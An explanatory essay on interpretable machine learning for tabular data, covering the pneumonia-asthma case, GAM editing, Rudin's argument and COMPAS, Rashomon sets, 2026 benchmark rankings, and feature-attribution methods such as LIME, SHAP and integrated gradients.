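The best-known argument for readable models comes from a multi-institution project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers tried many kinds of model, and neural networks did best. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

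Another team on the project trained a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took this to the doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals treated them as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

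So the rule described the records accurately. But the label recorded whether patients died after the care they received, while the project was meant to identify who would be in danger without that care. A hospital that followed the model might send people with asthma home because intensive care had saved earlier patients like them. A test set from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so a model that had learned it would score better.

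The neural network had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or without the asthma feature. They rejected the network because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. They worried that pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and that the network would therefore recommend sending them home as well. They had no evidence of this, but they couldn't rule it out by inspecting the network. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but which could be corrected by changing the sign of one weight.

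Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with GAMs. It covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, from age and heart rate to blood tests and chest X-rays, and 1,542 of the patients had died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the remaining 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 |
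| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 |

The differences are small, and the table has no neural network. On this dataset the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the GAM with pairs probably performs close to them but not clearly better. Researchers still dispute how far such results apply to other data. Part of the GAM's lead over logistic regression came from its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and when the GAM with pairs used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

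The asthma term was easy to find among the graphs and, as expected, it wrongly lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did the same. The project had missed these two in the 1990s because the rule system produced no rules about them and nobody could see them in the neural network. If the network had gone into use with only its asthma problem fixed, it would probably have underestimated the risk for these patients too.

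### Oddities in the records

Other graphs revealed problems with the hospitals' record-keeping. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, because the hospitals entered 0 whenever staff did not measure the heart rate or assumed it was normal. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The curve still has a value at 80, but no patient data supports it. If a new hospital entered every patient's actual heart rate, the predictions for most of its patients would rely on this unsupported part of the curve.

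Most patients also had a BUN of 0, and the model gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues think that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well. In that case, the 0 reflects a doctor's impression of the patient, and it would lose that meaning if a hospital started testing everyone.

The age curve is flat up to about 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and has small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that the jump at 67 might come from retirement and changes in health insurance. They wonder whether the jump at 86 comes from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but the error bars are wider there and the jump may be an artifact of the model. The curve also drops after 100, which they attribute to the small number of patients that old. A spline fitted to the same data missed this kind of detail.

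### Editing a curve

An editor can repair the asthma term by deleting it, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting it treats patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients without it, although the doctors thought asthma raised the risk for untreated patients. Redrawing it requires deciding how much asthma should raise the score, and that number has to come from medical knowledge because hardly any of the patients with asthma in the data went untreated.

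The repair is also hard to test. Patients with asthma did die less often in the old records, so a corrected model should predict those records slightly worse than the original model does, and an editor who judged the change by AUC on those records would undo it.

Caruana advises against deleting the asthma feature before training. As with race or nationality, other features such as wheezing can act as proxies for it, and the error is then spread across several curves where nobody will look for it. If the feature is kept during training, more of its effect collects in one term that an editor can remove afterwards. Any pairwise terms that include asthma would need the same attention.

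Whether a curve needs editing depends on how the model will be used. An insurer forecasting how many patients will survive and what their care will cost should keep the asthma term as it is, because the term makes the forecast more accurate as long as hospitals keep treating patients with asthma as before.

### Too many terms, and terms that overlap

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. A doctor could look through 56 graphs in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms, using 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Instead of reading all of these terms, they sorted them by their contribution to a single patient's score. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the top six terms were all drugs, most of them used in cancer treatment. Together these multiplied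 the odds by about 4.7. This is a good way to check one prediction, but reviewers will miss a wrong curve that affects one patient in a thousand unless they happen to check such a patient's prediction.

Krishnamoorthy counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to go through a complete model. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, an EBM had 12,593 conditions, while XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, had 1,478. I don't think this shows that the boosted trees are easier to read, because the count treats every step in a curve as a separate condition, whereas a person takes in a curve at a glance. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the count does not measure mental difficulty. For a single prediction, the EBM averaged about 29 conditions across twelve datasets and XGBoost about 279.

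Overlapping features cause a subtler problem, because an EBM would divide the effect of missed payments between the lender's columns for payments and reminder letters, much as the logistic regression did. A reader who sees two modest curves may conclude that missed payments matter only moderately. Worse, an editor may reason that letters don't cause defaults and delete their curve, an easy edit that removes half of the evidence about missed payments.

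Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model would change the graphs of the remaining features. A graph therefore describes a feature's role in one model, given everything else in it. It does not show what would happen if someone changed that feature in the world.

A graph helps only if the reader knows enough to be surprised by it. Almost anyone would question the asthma rule, but it takes a doctor to know that a healthy BUN is between 10 and 20, and someone familiar with the records to know what a 0 means. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. That is one researcher's experience rather than a count, but it suggests that a reader may have many errors to find. Errors that match the reader's expectations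 are the hardest to notice, and a reader with mistaken expectations may change a curve that was right. Experiments can test whether people catch such errors in practice.

### What the curves can reveal about treatment

A curve distorted by treatment is useful evidence for studying medical care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the risk of untreated illness should change smoothly as a blood test gets worse. But doctors often start treatment at a round number. If the treatment works, patients just past that number may do better than those just short of it, and the curve will have a sudden jump or a dip there.

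They built a program on top of an EBM to search for such places. To find jumps, it compares how well the curve fits the outcomes with the jump and with a slope in its place. This comparison matters because tree-based curves consist of small steps, most of which mean nothing. To find dips, the program looks for points where the curve changes direction.

In the pneumonia data, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. Patients with creatinine above 5, a sign of advanced kidney trouble, also had a lower risk. In each of three intensive care datasets from a single hospital system, which together span about three decades, patients with a blood sodium level above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, although 155 is much further from the healthy range. The risk starts to fall at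 150, and in the newest dataset doctors began giving more water and electrolytes at about the same level. Other jumps in risk faded over the years, including those at ages 50, 55 and 60, but one at age 80 remained.

The treatment records make the explanation much more believable than the curves alone. They still don't prove that patients with a sodium level of 147 would benefit from earlier treatment, since doctors may treat the groups differently in unrecorded ways. A clinical trial could settle that, and the curves can help researchers choose which patients to study.

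### Neighbours, forests and networks

A nearest-neighbour classifier judges a new applicant by finding the most similar past borrowers, say five, and predicting from how many of them defaulted. It has no weights or curves to read, but a loan officer can read the five files, which is a natural way to explain a decision. However, finding those files by hand among thousands is impractical, and the prediction does not divide into contributions from each feature. An editor can easily correct a single file, but to remove the asthma pattern, they would have to change the recorded outcomes of many patients who really did survive.

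A person can read a single tree in a random forest or boosted model, but there are too many trees to read the model as a whole. Krishnamoorthy describes a model with 200 trees, each four questions deep, in which one measurement from a heart test might appear in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds, combined with different features each time. All 200 trees contribute to every prediction. Someone editing the model who finds a bad split in one tree can't tell whether the other trees compensate for it or repeat it.

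In a neural network, the first layer mixes all the features, and each later layer mixes the results again. A patient's asthma affects thousands of internal numbers, each of which also depends on other features. No single weight represents the effect of asthma, so the owners can't redraw it. They can retrain the network on altered data, but they can't read the new network either.

### Newer designs

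Krishnamoorthy's own proposal is an ensemble of trees small enough to read. The method first builds a list of simple conditions, each based on at most two of the original features. It then grows shallow trees, allowing each original feature to appear in only one of them, so that no feature is spread across 30 trees. Finally, it refits the numbers at all the leaves together, using a logistic regression with a lasso penalty that sets many of them to zero. Unlike an EBM, a tree in this ensemble can combine three or more features without anyone specifying the combination in advance.

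On twelve mostly medical datasets, these models had an average AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.838 for XGBoost and 0.853 for the EBM. A reviewer would have to read an average of 72 conditions, compared with 1,773 for XGBoost. The restriction still allows a feature used in a tree to appear in separate terms outside the trees. When Krishnamoorthy forbade this too, the average AUC dropped to 0.813. The rules also vary with the training data. On a heart disease dataset, one of the most frequent combinations of three features appeared in only 3 of 15 fits, so a reviewer who approves one version may find quite different rules in the next.

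Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, give every case its own linear model. They start with a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts new rows without further training. They fit one linear model to the network's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the network's activations to find the 400 most similar training rows, then fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. Adding the two models' weights gives a single linear rule, which makes the prediction.

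The method is considerably more accurate than older readable models. On one collection of 181 datasets, it averaged 81.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for an EBM and 73.8% for logistic regression. The foundation model itself averaged 83.0%. A person can also see what each feature contributes to the rule's score, but not how the features determined which 400 rows the network picked. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a feature with a weight of zero may still have changed the prediction by changing that selection. A slightly different case may also get a noticeably different rule. A person who dislikes a weight can correct it for one applicant, but the next applicant gets a new rule from the same unreadable network.

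## Does a readable classifier have to be less accurate?

The foundation model behind Eisenberg and colleagues' method predicted better than an EBM or a logistic regression, as many developers would expect. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues write that people today often have to choose between readable models with limited performance and "black boxes", whose logic nobody can follow.

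A large enough neural network can closely imitate any sum of curves, and many other functions too. This extra freedom helps on new cases only if the data contain a pattern that a GAM can't express and enough cases to find it. The simple argument for expecting a readable classifier to be less accurate is that the best network should fit the data at least as well as the best GAM, but this holds only for the training cases.

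### Rudin's argument

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University disputed the belief that readable classifiers must be less accurate, and urged developers to build readable models from the start. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or a blood test. On such data, Rudin argued, a carefully made simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one. Reading a model can even make the final version more accurate, because people who see what the model does can find and fix faults in the data, then refit the model.

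Rudin also thought that explaining a black box afterwards was a poor substitute for using a readable model. If a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong about some cases. Rudin considered that too great a risk in decisions about someone's liberty or health if a readable model would do as well. Developers can test whether it would, but Rudin complained that they often assume the answer.

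The GAM with pairwise interactions did slightly better than boosted trees on the pneumonia data, which supports Rudin's view. The most famous evidence comes from the criminal courts.

### COMPAS and the two-feature model

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents have ever been in prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk and 8 to 10 as high. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), it has assessed over a million people since 1998. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, does not publish the full model.

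In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College asked whether COMPAS was accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes their experiment. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

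The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%. Dressel and Farid then fitted a linear model with only two features, age and the number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that this model was also 67% accurate. None of these figures is impressive, because predicting that no defendant would reoffend is right 52% of the time.

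Equivant replied that COMPAS uses only six of its 137 data points for the prediction, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. That makes the contrast less striking, but COMPAS's secret formula still did no better than a public one with two features.

The experiment suggests that courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy, but it doesn't rule out a better black box that would beat the two-feature model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, tested this with data from Broward County, Florida, and from Kentucky. They trained readable models and black boxes to predict six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years. The black boxes did not do significantly better on any of these twelve problems, and the readable models generally beat the risk scores already in use. Rudin co-wrote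 the paper, so this is not a neutral test, but the code and the Florida data are publicly available. Both kinds of model did worse when they were trained on data from one state and tested in the other.

Lin and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found similar accuracy, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. But people did worse than the algorithms on three other datasets, especially when they weren't told whether their answers were right. In one of these, the researchers added ten more facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. The half of the defendants whom people judged riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, barely better than chance, while the half that a logistic regression ranked riskiest included 80%. So two features are not always enough, but the model that used the extra ones well was still a weighted sum.

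### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for such results is that a dataset usually allows a great many models that are about equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose F is a family of models, L(f) is the loss of a model f, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. For a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

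R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way and also allows a margin that is a percentage of the best loss.

An example with one weight shows why a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose the lender's best weight for missed payments is 0.8, and a different weight w raises the loss by 0.04 × (w − 0.8)². With a margin of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every weight from 0.3 to 1.3. The lender would like a whole number, so that staff can add up points by hand, and the set contains 1. A range of length 1 always contains a whole number, whatever the best weight is. With a margin of 0.0025, the range is half as long. It still contains 1 here, but if the best weight were 0.5, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.75 and contain no whole number.

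Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr generalized this argument in 2022. If every model in a larger family has a readable one nearby, then a wide enough Rashomon set must contain a readable model. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Point scores meet it because they are spread evenly among weighted sums, but a neural network for recognizing faces may have no readable model nearby.

Noisy outcomes make the set larger. Suppose a model puts a share e of cases in the wrong category, and chance then flips a share ρ of the labels, regardless of the features. The model's measured error becomes

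ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

Suppose a complex model has an error of 10% and a readable one 15%. If random noise flips 30% of the labels, the measured errors are 34% and 36%. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so a Rashomon set with a margin of three points now includes the readable model. Noise also gives complex models more random patterns to overfit. Noisy labels may be why reoffending is so hard to predict with any model, since an arrest depends on later events that no questionnaire records.

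What the smaller gap means depends on the source of the noise. If the noise is real chance, such as a borrower unexpectedly losing a job, nobody could have predicted it and the complex model offers little advantage. But if the noise comes from clerks entering the wrong labels, the complex model is still five points better at predicting what really happened, and the bad records hide this.

### Listing all the good trees

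A large Rashomon set is of little use to someone who can't find its members. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that a dataset with ten yes-or-no features can have more than a trillion near-best trees with four levels of questions. Yet these may be a tiny share of all possible trees, so trying trees at random would miss them.

Programs that list them usually give each tree this score, where lower is better:

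share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.02, an extra leaf has to correct at least 2% of the cases to be worth adding. The program finds the tree with the lowest score and then lists every tree whose score is within, say, 3% of the lowest.

SORTeD, the program by Arslan and colleagues, lists the trees from best to worst. Any first question splits the cases into two groups, and the program keeps a sorted list of good subtrees for each group. Suppose lower scores are better, the best subtree adds 0.10 to the score in both groups, and the second-best adds 0.40 on the left and 0.32 on the right. The best tree with this first question then scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next-best tree uses the second-best subtree on the right and scores 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42, whereas using the second-best on the left would give 0.50. The program computes further subtrees only as needed, so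 a user can stop at any time and keep the best trees so far. SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, an earlier program that returned the trees unsorted.

PRAXIS saves more time by estimating (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*). Before it explores a question further, it quickly builds a decent subtree for each group. If the two subtrees together score above the limit, it drops the question. This can discard good trees, because a slower search might have found better subtrees. But on each of 22 datasets where the researchers knew the full set of good trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of it on average.

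PRAXIS took 35 seconds on a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, while SORTeD took nearly 35 hours. PRAXIS processed 11 million rows of physics data in 40 minutes, and no other program finished within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. On a dataset of 4,966 defendants with COMPAS scores, PRAXIS took a tenth of a second.

With such a list, a person can look for an accurate tree that also avoids a certain feature or treats two groups more equally, without building that requirement into the fitting procedure. Arslan and colleagues compared ten million trees in this way. However, the trees on the list are chosen for being nearly as accurate as the best single tree, and other kinds of model may be more accurate. If boosted trees are five points more accurate than the best single tree, every tree on the list is at least about five points less accurate than the boosted trees. Ewald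 and colleagues therefore search several families of models at once and exclude a family if none of its models comes close enough to the best model overall.

### Where readable models rank in 2026

TabArena is a public benchmark that compares models on tabular data. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, of which 38 are for classification. TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000. A model rated 400 points above another should have the lower error on about 91% of datasets.

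*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from late October 2026 and includes their own company's model. The table gives the best version of some well-known models on the classification datasets. The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, if the user picked the best of all 99 entries for each dataset.

| Model | Kind | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
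|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1929 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1845 | 9% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1416 | 19% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1365 | 20% |
| EBM | Readable | 1302 | 22% |
| Linear model | Readable | 1070 | 32% |

These ratings imply that an EBM would beat LightGBM on about a third of datasets but would beat LimiX-2 on only about 3%. The foundation models are still improving. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) shows a newer version, LimiX-2-1016, in first place in November.

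Elo measures how often a model wins, and the last column better shows by how much. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.850, cutting the error by 22% means raising the AUC to about 0.883, which could matter a lot in a hospital. But LightGBM has most of this gap too, so choosing an EBM over boosted trees sacrifices very little accuracy. With default settings, the EBM even rates slightly higher than XGBoost, 1245 against 1225, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

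The EBM's rating of 1302 slightly overstates how well a readable model does, because it comes from combining the predictions of EBMs with different settings, and a person would have to read all of them. Without this combining, a tuned EBM has a rating of 1268.

So Rudin's claim has held up fairly well against the boosted trees that were standard in 2019. It looks weaker against the newer tabular foundation models, which now lead by a wide margin. These averages don't show how large the gap is on a particular lender's or court's data. TabArena includes only tables where a random split into training and test cases makes sense, but a lender has to make predictions about applicants who come later than those in its training data. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, which includes tests on later periods and on new groups of cases. Linear models would beat XGBoost on about 28%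 of its classification datasets, compared with 15% on TabArena. The two collections also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that complex models lose some of their lead when conditions change.

Some researchers accept that readable models can be less accurate and try to limit the loss. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which use a few rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. One hybrid for the COMPAS data has three rules based on age and criminal record, including one that predicts no reoffending for anyone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. A random forest handles everyone the rules don't cover. The researchers found that some demographic groups mostly got decisions from the rules, while others mostly got them from the black box. Adding a constraint on this difference during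 training reduced it considerably, with little loss of accuracy.

### Images, sound and free text

Rudin's argument about tables does not carry over to raw images, because a single pixel means almost nothing. A person could plot a GAM's curve for every pixel, but the curves would only show how brightness at each point affects the score. If a cat moves a little to the left, nearly every pixel changes and the sum of the curves may change completely. A neural network can learn edges and shapes that it recognizes in different places, but these features have no names, which makes the network hard to read. Sound has the same problem, since a recording consists of thousands of pressure measurements per second.

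Free text is a partial exception. A weighted sum of word counts is readable and often good enough to sort messages by topic, but it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Developers can sometimes turn text or images into a table that a readable model can use, for example by having a radiologist record the size and shape of a tumour from a scan. If a neural network fills in the table instead, people can see how the model uses the measurements but not how the network produced them.

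### Equally accurate models can disagree

Having many good models to choose from helps Rudin's case, but it also makes any one of them harder to learn from. Suppose the lender picks one model from the Rashomon set. A second model in the set would change the decision for 30 of 1,000 applicants, and a third would change it for 40 others. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of the other models, here 7%. Discrepancy is the largest share whose decision would change if the lender switched to a single other model, here 4%. Those 70 applicants can read the chosen model to see exactly why it approved or refused them, but they can't learn from it that an equally accurate model would have decided otherwise.

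The models can also differ in which features matter. Woźnica and colleagues describe two equally accurate loan models, one that bases a refusal mainly on income and another that bases it mainly on credit history. Someone who read only the first might conclude that the data show income to be decisive, even though they support both models equally well. Ewald and colleagues found that a feature's importance can vary substantially between families of models, so comparing several trees may not be enough.

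This makes it possible to choose a model because its explanation is convenient, which Woźnica and colleagues call x-hacking. A lender that doesn't want to discuss credit history could search the set for a model that relies on income instead, without losing accuracy. The researchers tested AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that build and select models automatically, on 28 datasets. H2O's near-best models differed more in their predictions and in how they used features than AutoGluon's did, which leaves more room for x-hacking.

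Looking at more models helps somewhat. Arslan and colleagues compared the feature rankings from the single best tree and from the 100 best trees with the ranking from the 10,000 best. The single best tree usually gave the correct top few features, but its full ranking was close to the 10,000-tree ranking on only 5 of 29 datasets. The 100-tree ranking was close on 17.

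## What does a feature attribution tell you about an unreadable classifier?

When a lender uses boosted trees or a neural network for accuracy, its staff can't read the model to tell applicants why they were refused. Instead, they run a second program that produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of a fitted model that doesn't come from reading the model itself. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its part in one prediction. For example, it might attribute a 0.35 increase in an applicant's predicted risk to missed payments and a 0.25 increase to a recent move.

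These numbers look like the contributions in a GAM, but a GAM really does add up its contributions to get the score. A neural network contains no such terms, so somebody has to define a feature's "part in the prediction" before a program can compute it. The main methods define it differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 means the same ranking of features and 0 means no relation.)

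### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a classifier relies on a feature across a whole test set, and doesn't explain single predictions. To measure the importance of missed payments, a program shuffles that column, so that each borrower gets another borrower's number, and leaves the other columns unchanged. If the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.71, the importance is 0.09.

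This helps a developer see which columns the classifier needs, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused. It can also mislead when columns overlap. The lender's fitted model splits its weight between two identical columns, missed payments and reminder letters. If the program shuffles only one of them, the other still carries the same information, so each column looks less important than missed payments really are.

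### LIME

LIME explains one prediction by imitating the classifier near that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that even a complicated function may be nearly straight over a short distance, so a small linear model may be a good enough copy there. For a text, the program works like this:

1. Make, say, 5,000 copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each.
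2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Use a lasso to choose a handful of words that predict the scores well.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to those words and report its weights as the explanation.

For an image, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words. It never looks inside the classifier, so it works on any kind.

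The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. Suppose a classifier uses only the size of the loan, and outputs 1 (refuse) above $5,000 and 0 otherwise. An applicant asks for $9,000. If the program tries loans of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 thousand dollars, every output is 1 and the fitted slope is 0. If it tries 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 thousand and weights them equally, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the slope is 0.075 per thousand dollars. So the applicant might hear that the size of the loan makes no difference, or that every extra thousand adds 7.5 percentage points of risk. Neither explanation includes the $5,000 limit, which is what the applicant needs to know.

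Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case. The program can at least measure how well its linear model fits the copies and report the result to the user. The choice of components also limits what an explanation can show. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't explain this, because the tint is in every patch.

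### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a method called SHAP, in which the features are the members and the prediction is what they earn. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

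Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. The number of features in S is |S|, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the M features in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i becomes known, over all of those orders.

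Suppose a model has two yes/no features. A is whether the applicant missed a payment and B is whether the applicant moved recently. For an applicant who did both, the outputs are:

| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Only A | 0.30 |
| Only B | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

With two features there are two orders, so each fraction is 1/2:

A: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.35

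B: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the model's output when both features are known and its output when neither is. On its own, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when both are known, and the formula splits it equally between them. The attributions don't show this interaction, because a model that always adds 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B would get the same values. That model's output with only A known would be 0.45 instead of 0.30.

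Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's value must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact values take a lot of computation because the number of sets of features doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20. Their program Kernel SHAP therefore fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of the sets. It follows LIME's procedure but takes the weights from Shapley's formula instead of from a hand-picked width.

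### What a Shapley value depends on

A classifier needs a value in every column, so "unknown" has to mean something. Usually the program fills the gaps with values from a reference population and averages the outputs. The choice of population can reverse the explanation. For a linear model, this method gives each feature

weight × (the applicant's value − the average value in the reference population)

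In the lender's logistic regression, missed payments have a weight of 0.8. If the reference population averages one missed payment, an applicant with three gets an attribution of 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6 on the log-odds scale. If the lender instead compares the applicant with people it refused, who average four, the attribution is 0.8 × (3 − 4) = −0.8, and the same three missed payments count in the applicant's favour. Both attributions are correct relative to their reference populations.

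Programs also differ in which values they fill in. The marginal version takes them from anyone in the reference population, and the conditional version takes them only from people who match the applicant on the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose the lender's model has a weight of 0.8 on missed payments and 0 on letters, and the average is 1 in both columns. The marginal version assigns 1.6 to missed payments and 0 to letters. In the conditional version, the number of letters determines the number of missed payments, so whichever feature comes first adds 1.6 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.8, although the model never uses the letters.

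For an auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses, the conditional answer is wrong. The marginal answer is right in this case, but the program gets it by running the model on borrowers with three missed payments and one letter, who never existed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that using such cases can make the answer badly misleading. If two features always match in the data, a model can make one set of predictions on every real case and still have the SHAP values of a quite different model, because its outputs on the impossible cases can be set to produce those values.

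### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Neural network software already computes gradients during training, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. They are a network's closest equivalent to the weights of a linear model.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that a gradient is zero wherever the function is flat, even if the feature decided the outcome. In the example of the $5,000 limit, the gradient at $9,000 is zero. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input:

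attribution of feature i = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient of feature i along the line

In practice the program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even on a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attribute the whole increase of 1 to it and nothing to the second. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because changing either one first has no effect and then changing the other adds 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective".

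Mathematical conditions can't determine which attribution method to use, since each method has its own list of conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying a given set of conditions, and supply four new sets that only integrated gradients satisfies.

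The choice of baseline affects the attributions as much as the choice of reference population affects SHAP values. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If a network recognizes a black cat by its colour, the explanation will leave out the black pixels.

### Counterfactual explanations

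A counterfactual explanation gives no scores. It states a small change to the case that would have changed the decision. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is 20% or more. Its applicant with three missed payments and two years at the address has a 69% chance, and two possible explanations are:

- With no missed payments, the prediction would have been 17% and the lender would have approved the loan.
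- With ten years at the address, the prediction would have been 17% and the lender would have approved the loan.

Anyone with access to the classifier can check these statements by running it on the changed case. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes finding such cases by searching for the x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the classifier, y′ is the score the applicant wanted and d is the distance from the applicant's actual case x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

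The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. The same paper tests a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the program looked for the nearest student with an average prediction. When one grade point counted the same as one exam point, the answer was a student with a grade-point average of −1.6. After the researchers divided each feature by its typical spread, the answer was a student with the same 3.7 average and an exam score of 32.4.

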